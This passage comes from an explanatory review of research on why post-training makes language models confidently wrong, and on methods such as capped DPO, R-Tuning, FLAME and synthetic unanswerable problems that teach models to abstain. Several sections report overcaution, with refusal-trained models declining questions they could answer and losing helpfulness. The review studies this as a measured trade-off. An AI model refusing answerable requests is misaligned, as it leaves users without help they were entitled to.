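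The study's results conflict on whether the assistants also knew less. The main results show accuracy falling by 8 to 11 points, but an appendix that breaks the results down by dataset shows it rising. For Mistral-7B, the appendix figures work out to about 36% accuracy for the base model and 48% for the assistant. The rise in near-certain errors is the more reliable finding because it appears in both sets of results.

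### How much comes from the chat format

Assistants normally receive questions in special formatting that separates the user's turns from their own. Huang and colleagues tested three assistants without this formatting and still found 4.1 to 13.7 times as many wrong answers given with near certainty as in the base models. They conclude that changes to the models themselves account for most of the rise, but their counts don't support this for two of the three models.

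| Model | Base model | Assistant, chat format | Assistant, plain prompt | Share of the rise that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 | 51% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 | 34% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 | 15% |

For Llama, removing the chat format eliminated 85% of the increase. The prompts also differed slightly, because the base models saw two solved examples and the assistants with plain prompts saw none. The chat format had a much smaller effect on average calibration error in the experiment by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues. This difference may be because a modest shift in confidence can move many answers across a threshold as high as 0.95.

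These counts also differ from those in the main comparison, where the Qwen3-8B assistant made 1,768 near-certain errors instead of 924. The exact multiples mean little, then, but the direction is the same every time.

### Which stage adds the confidence

An appendix to *The Alignment Paradox* separates the effects of preference training from those of supervised fine-tuning in Tülu 3, whose developers released a version after each stage. Answers were about three tokens long throughout, so changes in length don't distort the comparison.

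| Stage of Tülu 3 8B | Near-certain wrong answers | Near-certain right answers, share of all questions | Share of near-certain answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63 | 6.5% | 4% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 258 | 13.3% | 8% |
| After DPO | 621 | 21.3% | 12% |
| After verifiable rewards | 852 | 24.6% | 13% |

DPO added 363 wrong answers given with near certainty, the most of any stage and almost half of the total increase. Supervised fine-tuning caused the largest relative increase, quadrupling a small number. The last stage, which used no judgement of which answer people would prefer, added another 231.

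DPO also made the model near-certain of roughly 1,800 more right answers. Wrong answers made up about 17% of the net increase in near-certain answers at that stage, more than three times the 5% error rate implied by a probability of 0.95. On this evidence, preference training made the model more confident in its errors than it was after supervised fine-tuning.

Huang and colleagues found a larger jump in Zephyr, a model based on Mistral-7B, where near-certain errors rose from 13 to 655 at the DPO stage. The base model had made 186. Supervised fine-tuning more likely reduced that number to 13 by teaching the model to answer in full sentences than by making it less confident in wrong answers. Ordinary words such as "the" often have plausible alternatives, which lowers the average probability of a sentence even when the model gives the name in it a high probability. At a threshold of 0.80, the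 supervised model made more confident errors than the base model (1,473 against 1,341).

### Smaller tests of preference training

Huang and colleagues also ran smaller experiments that better isolate the effect of DPO. They gave the finished Mistral-7B assistant one pass of DPO on 3,000 pairs of answers. Before this extra training, it made 1,615 near-certain errors in this test. The count rose to 1,630 in one reported result and 1,641 in another when the pairs came from UltraFeedback, a dataset of judgements by AI models, and to 1,718 when they came from Anthropic's dataset of human preferences.

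The small increase with human preferences, about 6%, is the most direct evidence here on the effect of people's judgements. The two datasets contain different requests and answers, so the gap between them may be unrelated to who judged the pairs. The much larger rise in Tülu 3 could be due to more preference data or a less confident starting model.

Repeated passes over the same pairs did more harm. After eight passes on UltraFeedback, the Mistral assistant made 2,409 near-certain errors, 49% more than at the start, and its accuracy had fallen by about four points. In a supervised version of Llama 3.1, a second pass raised the count by 29%, from 102 to 132, but the study doesn't include a count from before the first pass. Qwen3-8B didn't show the same steady growth in confidence under DPO.

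Two other studies found little or no harm from preference training. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that supervised fine-tuning generally made LLaMA-7B's calibration worse, while RLHF left it about the same. But GPT-4, not people, ranked the answers used for RLHF, and that stage trained only a small set of added parameters. Training this way had also limited the loss of calibration during supervised fine-tuning, so the result may show that training so few parameters does little harm.

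In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) compared training methods on the same data, starting with a Qwen3-4B assistant already trained with reinforcement learning. Their training covered seven tasks, including trivia, mathematics and reading comprehension, and used known solutions rather than human preferences.

| Training | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Starting assistant | 0.163 | 0.806 |
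| Further supervised fine-tuning | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Xie and colleagues write in their abstract that reinforcement learning and DPO "degraded confidence reliability", but both methods reduced calibration error. They attribute the reduction to higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy even if the model's confidence stays the same. On average, DPO did make confidence slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Much of that loss came from mathematics problems, where AUROC fell from 0.773 to 0.629. AUROC rose from 0.829 to 0.851 on trivia questions without supporting text, the closest of the seven tasks to Garrow's case. DPO therefore need not damage calibration if the training data reward correct answers.

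### Why DPO keeps widening the gap

Huang and colleagues trace the rise in confidence to the DPO loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. For each pair of answers, the loss depends on how far the model has moved towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one:

Δ = ln(P(preferred) / P₀(preferred)) - ln(P(rejected) / P₀(rejected))

P is the model's current probability for an answer and P₀ is the reference model's. The loss is

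-ln σ(βΔ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(-z))

and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Training begins with Δ at zero and a loss of about 0.69. The pressure to increase Δ is β × σ(-βΔ), which gets smaller as Δ grows but never reaches zero. When βΔ is 2, the pressure is 24% of what it was at the start. At 4 it is under 4%, and at 8 it is less than 0.1%.

The argument is that a model with no knowledge of the answer can always reduce the loss by making its probabilities more extreme, until it is certain of something it never learned. However, the formula for this pressure is the same whether a pair is about a familiar figure like Napoleon or an unfamiliar one like Garrow. Supervised fine-tuning similarly keeps raising the probability of the example answer until it reaches 1.

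The model also doesn't necessarily become more confident in the preferred answer as Δ grows. Suppose both answers start with a probability of 1%, and training lowers the preferred one to 0.5% and the rejected one to 0.01%. Δ has risen from 0 to about 3.9, yet the preferred answer is only half as likely as before. Researchers have to measure how Δ in training relates to confidence on new questions, and the relationship evidently varies, as seen with Qwen3-8B.

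Δ also stops growing if raters disagree about a pair. Suppose four raters compare the invented biography of Garrow with "I don't know" and three prefer the invention. If all four judgements are in the data, three push Δ up and one pushes it down. They balance when σ(βΔ) is 0.75, which makes βΔ about 1.1, the same lead that the Bradley-Terry formula gives. Δ grows without limit only if the pair always has the same label. This is normal when a dataset contains one judgement per pair, and every further pass repeats that judgement as if it were new evidence. That repetition would explain why the number of passes mattered so much in the Mistral experiment.

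### Capping the margin

The remedy that Huang and colleagues propose is to stop rewarding a pair once its margin, βΔ, is large enough. They replace βΔ in the loss with a cap whenever it exceeds

cap = 3.8 × exp(-H / ln V)

H is the entropy of the reference model's probability distribution over the first token, which measures how widely the probability is spread, and V is the number of possible tokens. The cap is 3.8 when the reference model puts all its probability on one token and 1.4 when it gives every token equal probability. Once a pair reaches its cap, it no longer affects the model.

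After eight passes, the Mistral assistant trained with the cap made 1,559 near-certain errors instead of 2,409, a reduction of 35.3%, and kept its accuracy of 47.6%. After one pass, the reduction was only 2.4%. The cap mainly protects against overtraining, so a developer who trains briefly would gain little from it.

Making the cap depend on uncertainty may not matter much either. In a smaller test with 2,000 questions and slightly different settings, ordinary DPO led to 153 near-certain errors, a fixed cap to 142 and the adjustable cap to 138. The small difference between the two caps fits the formula, because models rarely come close to the maximum entropy. The Mistral assistant's average entropy on the test questions was about 0.9 out of a possible 10.4, which would lower the cap only from 3.8 to about 3.5.

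The cap also doesn't correct wrong answers. After eight passes, more than half of the capped model's answers were still wrong, although it assigned lower probabilities to some of the wrong ones. Software that checks probabilities would benefit, but a user reading the answers might notice no difference.

Developers can also repair calibration after preference training. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) describes further fine-tuning that cut the calibration error of preference-trained models from 14–20% to 2–7%. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) reports that training with a reward based on the model's own token probabilities improved calibration, at least on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), the underlying problem is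 that developers generally don't measure calibration, so training that improves accuracy can make calibration worse without anyone noticing.

Better calibration can help a model decide when to look up an answer. Xie and colleagues let a model look up a trivia question only when its confidence fell below a chosen threshold. The original Qwen assistant's confidence was nearly always close to 0 or 1, so it looked up 25–31% of questions whether the threshold was 0.1 or 0.9. After supervised fine-tuning on its own correct answers, the share of questions it looked up rose with the threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, it looked up 58% of questions and gained 95% as much accuracy as it would have by looking up all of them.

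### Can a model tell that it doesn't know?

There is good evidence that models contain information about the limits of their knowledge, but that their answers often don't reflect it. Without this information, training could at best teach a model to decline whole categories of questions.

In 2025, Anthropic described a "can't answer" circuit in its model Claude, a set of connected internal features that makes the model decline to answer. The circuit is active by default, and a familiar name switches it off. This suggests how a model can hallucinate when the name is familiar but the requested fact is not. Two mentions of Edith Garrow in the training text might be enough for her name to switch off the circuit, so that the model starts a biography it can't complete truthfully.

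Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied a similar decision in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, using ten assistants from five model families. Just before each model began to write, they compared its strongest candidate for starting an answer with its strongest candidate for starting a phrase such as "I don't know". In 97.6% of cases, this comparison predicted whether the model would answer or decline.

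The models leaned towards answering 27% of the questions that had no answer (range 11% to 41%). They also leaned towards declining about 32% of the questions that did have an answer, so they weren't simply too eager to respond. Nguyen and colleagues identified the parts of each model that influenced the decision, typically about 5% of those they examined. The parts that favored answering tended to act earlier than those that favored declining, which were often too weak to reverse the outcome.

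Strengthening the parts of the models that promoted declining reduced unjustified answers from 29.6% to 19.7%, but it raised unjustified refusals from 32.0% to 41.5%. A small classifier that used the same parts made the right decision 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the models themselves, and reduced unjustified refusals to 12.7%. The models therefore contained useful information that their behavior didn't reflect.

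These questions differ from a request about Garrow because some had no definite answer and others came with a text that didn't contain the answer. A model may detect a date missing from a supplied text more easily than one missing from its own memory. Nguyen and colleagues also didn't test any base models, so they can't say whether preference training made the models more likely to answer.

*The Alignment Paradox* presents some evidence that DPO made Mistral-7B's output more overconfident without erasing the internal signs of error. Huang and colleagues trained probes on activity from the model's middle and later layers to distinguish near-certain right answers from near-certain wrong ones. The probes had an AUROC of between 0.75 and 0.81 before DPO and between 0.77 and 0.80 after ten passes.

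A model can have internal signs that its answer is wrong without knowing the right one. For wrong answers given with near certainty, the researchers checked where the first token of the true answer ranked among the model's candidates. On TriviaQA, which has many questions about well-known subjects, the typical rank was 5 or 6. On PopQA, which has more obscure ones, it was 16 for Qwen and 42 for Mistral. On obscure subjects, the internal signs could therefore usually do no more than justify answering "I don't know".

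### Abstention that base models lack

Good calibration in a base model is little help to someone who reads only its answers. The five base models in *The Alignment Paradox* each gave about 9,400 to 12,000 wrong answers, nearly all with probabilities below 0.95, but nothing in the text would have warned the reader. A badly calibrated assistant that declines half of the obscure requests could be safer for that person.

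Later training can produce such an assistant. Alibaba's finished version of Qwen 3 4B, for example, declined almost half of the requests for biographies. Claude's default of declining probably also comes from later training, since a model that only continues text is unlikely to decline a question. That training may not have been preference training, though.

Assistants differ greatly in how well they have learned when to say they don't know. Huang and colleagues told four assistants to write "I do not know" unless they were completely confident, then tested them on equal numbers of near-certain right and wrong answers.

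| Assistant | Near-certain errors removed | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.0% | 98.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 7.8% | 97.2% |
| Tülu 3 8B after DPO | 18.3% | 92.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.8% | 65.2% |

Qwen3-8B had given all of these answers a probability of at least 0.95, but when told it could decline to answer, it withdrew three-quarters of the wrong ones and only a third of the right ones. Its token probabilities were therefore a poor guide to which answers it could identify as doubtful. However, near-certain right answers outnumbered near-certain wrong ones by about three to one in the main test. At that ratio, the instruction would remove roughly four right answers for every three errors.

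## Synthetic data that keeps answers within what the model knows

Human raters can't tell whether the model being trained knows the facts in an answer, but developers can find out by testing it. They can therefore tailor synthetic data, which a model or a program writes or labels, to what the model being trained knows. Synthetic data can also consist of exercises in which a program detects everything the model makes up, so nobody has to check the facts by hand.

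Researchers have tried five kinds of synthetic data, and most of the experiments reduced false answers. But the model usually also declines requests it could have answered, or answers them less well. Most of the evidence comes from models that are small by current standards.

| Synthetic data | Source of the label | Largest model in a published comparison | Could the model lack the facts in the test? |
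|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own answers | The base model's writing and an automatic fact-checker | 70 billion parameters | Yes |
| "I don't know" examples | The model's own right and wrong answers | 13 billion | Yes |
| Artificial tasks | A program | 13 billion | No, the prompt contains them |
| Corrected preference pairs | A model judge | 14 billion | Sometimes |
| Unanswerable problems | A model that removes or changes information | 8 billion | No, the questions have no answer |

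### Learning from the model's own answers

After biographies written with retrieved text had made their pilot model less accurate, Lin and colleagues designed a training method, *FLAME*, that uses the model's own answers wherever facts matter:

1. A fine-tuned version of the model sorts requests into those that need facts, such as a brief history of coffee, and those that don't, such as a story about a pig who goes to the moon.
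2. For each factual request, the base model writes ten answers, guided by five similar requests with human answers. The other requests keep their human answers, and supervised fine-tuning uses both kinds.
3. The resulting model writes four answers to each of a new set of requests and grades how well they follow the instructions. The grades provide ordinary preference pairs.
4. For factual requests, an automatic checker also compares the claims in each answer with retrieved text. The most and least accurate answers form an extra pair, unless their grades for following instructions differ by more than half a point on a five-point scale.

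The table shows the results for biographies by Llama 2 70B.

| Training | Factual precision | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard supervised fine-tuning and DPO | 42.3% | 24.6 | 35.0 |
| Own answers in fine-tuning, then standard DPO | 46.3% | 24.0 | 28.7 |
| Own answers in fine-tuning, then DPO with the extra factual pairs | 47.9% | 25.9 | 28.5 |
| Base model with five examples in the prompt | 53.1% | 15.3 | 13.5 |

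Almost all of the reduction in false claims came from the change to supervised fine-tuning. The factual pairs added about two true claims per biography but hardly changed the number of false ones. They helped more on the factual requests from AlpacaEval, where false claims fell from 28.8 to 25.5 per answer and precision rose from 43.9% to 48.7%.

A model judge preferred the FLAME model's answers to the standard model's in 51.2% of comparisons on 805 general requests, which is effectively a tie. When Lin and colleagues used only pairs ranked by factual accuracy for DPO, the win rate fell to 40.8%, so accuracy alone was a poor goal. Limiting these pairs to factual requests also helped. In a version that started from standard fine-tuning, adding them for every request lowered the win rate from 51.7% to 46.8%.

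The FLAME model was still less precise than the prompted base model. It made more than twice as many false claims per biography, though it also made about 70% more true ones. Training a model on its own answers can keep it from imitating facts it doesn't know, but it can't remove errors the base model already makes, and nearly half the claims in the base model's biographies were false. The method seems to make the model more cautious about obscure people. The standard DPO model had written a long biography of Marianne McAndrew that was full of errors, while the FLAME model wrote a fairly short one.

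The gain also depends on the checker. Lin and colleagues tried to improve theirs by having a model select which sentences to check, so that a phrase like "Of course" wouldn't affect the score. False claims rose from 30.3 to 36.8 per biography, slightly above the count after standard training. The researchers blame mistakes in selecting the sentences. A fairly small flaw in the labels was enough to cancel the benefit of the factual pairs.

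### Testing the model to find what it doesn't know

Answers a model writes itself can still contain guesses, so another approach is to find the questions it gets wrong and train it to say when it is unsure. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) had each base model answer every question in a training set once. It then fine-tuned the model on the correct answers, each followed by a question about whether the model was sure. The example ended with "I am sure" if the model's own answer had been right, and "I am unsure" otherwise.

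They tested three models of 3 to 13 billion parameters on questions that rest on a false premise, mention invented concepts or have no known answer. The models declined 87–99% of these questions, compared with 1–35% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. In six of nine comparisons, the model with ordinary fine-tuning declined less often than the base model, although the prompt allowed refusal.

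A model that was unsure of everything would score 100% on that test, so Zhang and colleagues also used questions with known answers. They measured how reliably a model was more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. R-Tuning did better than ordinary fine-tuning in 10 of 12 comparisons. Both exceptions involved subjects absent from the training data, and the method must work on such subjects to help with unexpected requests.

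A variant of the method sorts questions without an answer key. The model answers each question ten times, and the researchers compute the entropy of its answers:

u = -Σ p ln p

Here p is the share of the ten attempts that gave a particular answer. If a model says five times that Edith Garrow was born in Glasgow, three times Edinburgh and twice Perth, u is about 1.03. Ten identical answers give 0, and ten different ones give 2.30. The half of the questions with the highest entropy get the label "unsure". This variant generally ranked answers better than the original, but it can't catch an error that the model repeats every time, as it often does when it is nearly certain of a wrong answer.

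Developers of widely used models have adopted similar methods. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its Llama 3 models, states that later training should teach a model to "know what it knows" instead of adding knowledge. Meta took passages from the training text and had Llama 3 answer questions about them several times. When the answers to a question were consistently informative but wrong, Meta had Llama 3 write a refusal and used it as the training example. Because the training text contains errors, Meta also collected a small set of labelled examples on sensitive topics where false or contradictory statements are common.

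Microsoft went further with Phi-4, which almost never admitted ignorance without special training. According to the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), the developers ran the model several times on each question to estimate its chance of answering correctly. For supervised fine-tuning, they paired questions it usually got right with the correct answer, and questions it usually got wrong with a refusal. They also added bogus questions, each paired with a refusal.

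Microsoft then used DPO to train Phi-4 to prefer a correct answer to a refusal and a refusal to a wrong answer, a ranking that raters may fail to provide. The pairs contained only the first five tokens of each response, where a model typically starts either to answer or to decline. This ranking correctly puts the reward for abstention between the rewards for a correct and a wrong answer, but doesn't determine where between them. A question that Phi-4 answered correctly one time in three would produce some pairs that favor answering and others that favor declining. The developer therefore doesn't choose a number for the guessing threshold, whereas it does when a program assigns the rewards.

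The *Phi-4 Technical Report* also gives an example of how a common test, SimpleQA, can hide the benefit of learning to decline. Small models get only 5–10% of its questions right, partly through lucky guesses. A model that scored 6% before learning to decline might afterwards get 3% right, get 3% wrong and decline 94%. If it had previously attempted every question, its wrong answers would have fallen from 94% to 3%, yet its F-score would drop from 6.0% to 5.7%. A score that subtracts wrong answers from right ones would rise from -88 to 0.

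### Too many refusals

A weak model gets many questions wrong, so training data built from its mistakes contains many refusals. Jha and colleagues used the R-Tuning idea to prepare Granite, a model with two billion parameters, for reinforcement learning, but replaced the answers to the questions it got wrong with "I don't know". After supervised fine-tuning, about 60% of Granite's responses were "I don't know", and reinforcement learning didn't correct this.

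After training, the model got 21.3% of open-ended mathematics problems right and 33.7% wrong, and declined 44.4%. Before any training, it got 46.0% right and 54.0% wrong. The version that first learned from 30% *random* refusals got more right (35%) and fewer wrong (26%) than this trained model.

This seems to conflict with Kang and colleagues' finding that refusals help only when they match what the model doesn't know. Jha and colleagues think the reason is the number of refusals, and suggest keeping them to 20–30% of the examples. The task may matter too, because a wrong answer in mathematics often comes from a reasoning error rather than a missing fact. On multiple-choice medical questions, the version with matched refusals kept more right answers than the random version (47% against 39%) but also gave more wrong ones (45% against 40%). With about 100 test questions, those differences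 are too small to show which was better.

General training data are harder to test, because a request such as "explain photosynthesis" has no single right answer. In *Knowledge Verification to Nip Hallucination in the Bud*, Wan, Huang and colleagues (2024) therefore had GPT-3.5 write a summary of the relevant knowledge, and three multiple-choice questions about it, for each training request that needed facts. They treated an example as unfamiliar if the base model didn't get all three questions right.

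They applied this to 70,000 examples written by stronger models and tried three remedies for the unfamiliar ones: deleting the example, adding the summary to the request, or replacing the answer with a refusal. Deletion lowered the share of answers with hallucinations in all 16 comparisons, across four models and four sets of test requests, by 0.5 to 9.6 percentage points, and helpfulness barely changed. This supports the concern that examples from stronger models can introduce unfamiliar facts that increase hallucination, but it suggests the effect is modest in general training data.

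Refusals often lowered hallucination more, but they also reduced helpfulness much more. On one set of requests, Llama 2 13B learned to decline 30% of the time, and its average helpfulness score fell from 7.99 to 5.68 out of 10. The answers it did give contained hallucinations about as often as after standard training (37.6% compared with 38.1%), but because it answered fewer requests, a user would have received about 26 answers with hallucinations per 100 requests instead of 38.

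In the most extreme case, Pythia 7B declined 94.7% of a sample of TruthfulQA questions. Because Wan and colleagues left refusals out of the hallucination rate, the model's reported rate of 60% is based on only about five answers. The refusals were selective, however, since standard models hallucinated considerably more often on the requests that the refusal-trained models declined.

GPT-3.5 wrote the summaries from memory, so the exams also contain any errors it made, and a model could fail an exam for disagreeing with a false statement. That risk is highest for obscure subjects, where the exams are most needed.

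### Exercises in which a program can spot an invention

Jones, Palangi and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Language Models to Hallucinate Less with Synthetic Tasks*, avoided unreliable judges by training on an artificial task. The model receives a list of random names and has to return, say, the first five whose first name starts with E. A simple program can detect any invented name by checking it against the list. At first, two models with 13 billion parameters, Orca and Vicuna, gave exactly the right answer less than 1% of the time, and more than 83% of their answers included a name that wasn't on the list.

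In the most successful method, the researchers left the model itself unchanged and trained a string of numbers attached to the system message, the standing instruction that comes before a user's request. During training, they penalized changes to the model's responses on 50,000 ordinary reading questions. They then tested the models on three real tasks, using GPT-4 to look for statements that the supplied text didn't support. The table shows the share of responses with at least one such statement.

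| Task | Orca, before → after | Vicuna, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Answering search queries from web passages | 12.2% → 10.5% | 26.2% → 24.6% |
| Summarizing meetings | 18.1% → 15.8% | 31.4% → 33.3% |
| Writing clinical reports from conversations | 47.0% → 28.6% | 50.2% → 42.3% |
| Average | 25.8% → 18.3% | 35.9% → 33.4% |

So the gain transferred, but unevenly. Clinical reports account for about four-fifths of Orca's average improvement, and Vicuna got slightly worse at summarizing meetings. In the clinical reports, Orca used 19% fewer medical terms that didn't appear in the conversation and only 1.4% fewer that did, so it wasn't simply writing less. Vicuna lost more real detail, using 15% fewer of the terms that did appear.

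Changing the whole model was riskier. When Jones and colleagues fine-tuned all of Orca on the names task and the reading questions, its average hallucination rate rose from 25.8% to 31.5%, even though it improved at the names task. Training Vicuna on the names task alone raised its rate to 58.2%, and its clinical reports contained almost no medical terms from the conversation. The researchers suspect that models learn accidental features of the artificial task. For example, correct lists of names contain no line breaks, so a model might learn to avoid line breaks and stop a clinical report after the first heading.

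The names task trains a model to stay within a supplied text. That could help it summarize Garrow's obituary, but a user who asks for her biography supplies no text. The bogus questions in Phi-4's training data match that situation more closely, because the model has to detect that it has no reliable answer.

### Turning false preferences around

Synthetic labels can also correct human preferences directly. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* describes a version of DPO for pairs in which raters may have chosen a fluent but false answer. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, first marks each answer as factual or not. If the preferred answer is false and the rejected one is true, the method swaps them so that the true answer is preferred.

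The method also demands a wider gap between true and false answers. For a shift of Δ towards the preferred answer, it changes the DPO loss from -ln σ(βΔ) to

-ln σ(β(Δ - λd))

where d is 1 if the preferred answer is true and the rejected one false, and 0 otherwise. The main experiments set λ to 100. If β is 0.1, for illustration, ordinary DPO has lost nearly all its force on a pair by the time Δ reaches 40. The modified version still pushes at almost full strength there, and its force falls to half only when Δ reaches 100.

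This is the opposite of the cap in *The Alignment Paradox*, which stops training on a pair early to prevent overconfidence. The researchers measured factuality and helpfulness but not calibration, so they can't rule out that the wider gap made the model more confident in its remaining errors.

All seven models were already finished assistants before they were trained on 45,000 pairs from a public preference dataset. The pairs included some false answers that a model had made by inserting two or three subtle errors into correct ones. In 10,000 pairs both answers were false, and the models still learned to prefer the one the original judges had liked better. The table shows the share of answers that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality.

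| Model | Before | Ordinary DPO | Modified DPO | AlpacaEval, before → modified DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% | 0.9% → 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% | 1.7% → 3.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% | 2.0% → 1.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% | 2.0% → 2.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% | 11.0% → 9.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% | 2.3% → 1.1% |
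| Gemma 2 2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% | 4.4% → 4.5% |

Ordinary DPO raised the rate in five of the seven models, and the modified version gave a lower rate than ordinary DPO in all seven. Even with the modified version, Gemma 2 2B ended with a slightly higher rate than it started with. For Qwen2.5-14B, swapping the labels alone gave 3.6% and the wider gap alone gave 3.2%, so both changes contributed.

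The first three columns of results use held-out requests from the dataset that supplied the training pairs. On AlpacaEval, a separate set of general requests, the trained models barely improve on the starting models. Qwen3-8B's starting rate was 42.4% on one set and 1.7% on the other, so the two sets can't be measuring exactly the same thing.

The choice of judge may explain part of the measured gain in factuality. GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and scored the results, so a model could improve its score by learning to produce answers that GPT-4o-mini rates highly. On a sample, its scores had a correlation of 0.8 with human scores, which is good but leaves room for bias. In one example, a user asked for help with hiding a divorce settlement from lawyers and the authorities. GPT-4o-mini scored the answer that went along with the request 1 out of 10 for factuality, on the grounds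 that it promoted illegal behavior. Some of the measured gain may therefore reflect better-behaved answers rather than more accurate ones.

The labelling instructions are a more serious problem for unfamiliar requests, because the judge must count an answer as non-factual if it is vague, incomplete or missing critical facts. "I don't know" could fail on all three grounds. If the judge also failed to recognize an invented biography of Garrow as false, the method would train the model to prefer the biography to "I don't know", with a wider gap between the two than in ordinary DPO.

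### Problems that have no answer

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can make a model decline far less often. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four small models on competition mathematics, giving 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. When the prompt allowed declining, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before this training and 8% after it. A drop is expected under that reward, because guessing scores better on average than declining whenever the model has any chance of being right.

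The remedy replaced a tenth of the training problems with unsolvable ones. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote these by altering the originals, for instance by deleting a necessary number or the question itself. On these problems, only "I don't know" earned the point. The table compares training with and without the unsolvable problems.

| Model | Declined, unanswerable word problems | Declined, unanswerable factual questions | Correct, 2023 competition problems |
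|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 57% → 47% |

The three larger models learned to decline on both kinds of questions, although all the training problems were mathematical. The smallest model hardly changed on the word problems and needed 30% synthetic problems before it declined reliably. Accuracy fell most on the competition test, which has only 40 problems. On four other mathematics tests, it mostly stayed the same or fell by up to five points.

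We can work out what this reward teaches. Let u be the chance, as far as the model can tell, that a problem is unanswerable, and p the chance that it would solve the problem if it were sound. Answering earns (1 - u)p on average and declining earns u, so declining pays when

p < u / (1 - u)

If 10% of problems are altered, a model that can't tell them from sound ones should decline any problem it has less than an 11% chance of solving. If half are altered, it should decline any problem it isn't certain to solve. This fits what Shi and colleagues found at higher shares of altered problems. When half were altered, Llama's average accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 36% to 25%.

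The same formula shows why the method may not help with Garrow. She had a date of birth, so u is close to 0 for a question about it, and even a wild guess has a higher expected reward than declining. Nobody can answer the factual questions in the test, such as where all aliens live, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 99% of them. But all the answerable questions were mathematical, so the study can't rule out that the model would also decline factual questions whose answers it knows.

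Two of the researchers reviewed a sample of 300 synthetic problems and judged about 87% to be properly made. In much of the rest, training may have rewarded the model for refusing a problem it could have solved. When GPT-4o wrote the problems instead, only 67% passed, so the quality of the data depends heavily on the model that produces it.

### Labels that fit only one model

A label such as "this model doesn't know Garrow's birthday" applies only to the model it was made for. In Wan and colleagues' exams, about 30% of the training examples were unfamiliar to Pythia 7B, a much larger share than for Llama 2 or Mistral models of the same size. Refusals made for Pythia would teach the other models to decline requests they can answer, and examples chosen for Llama 2 would teach Pythia to guess.

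Labels can also go out of date during training. If fine-tuning makes the model forget a fact, an example that once trained it to state what it knew would then train it to guess. Conversely, Granite solved more mathematics problems after reinforcement learning, so refusals based on its first attempts would have included problems it was about to learn to solve.

Methods differ in how much they rely on outdated information about what the model knows. Phi-4's refusals depend on what the base model could answer. FLAME's fine-tuning examples also come from the base model, but its preference pairs are more recent because the model writes them after supervised fine-tuning. A conservative reward model can score new answers at any time, but what counts as unfamiliar was fixed when it was trained.

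Developers can retest the model after each stage, but ten attempts at each of 100,000 questions means generating a million answers, and long answers also need a fact-checker. None of these experiments measured how many wrong answers or needless refusals come from outdated labels, so it isn't clear how often retesting would be worthwhile.
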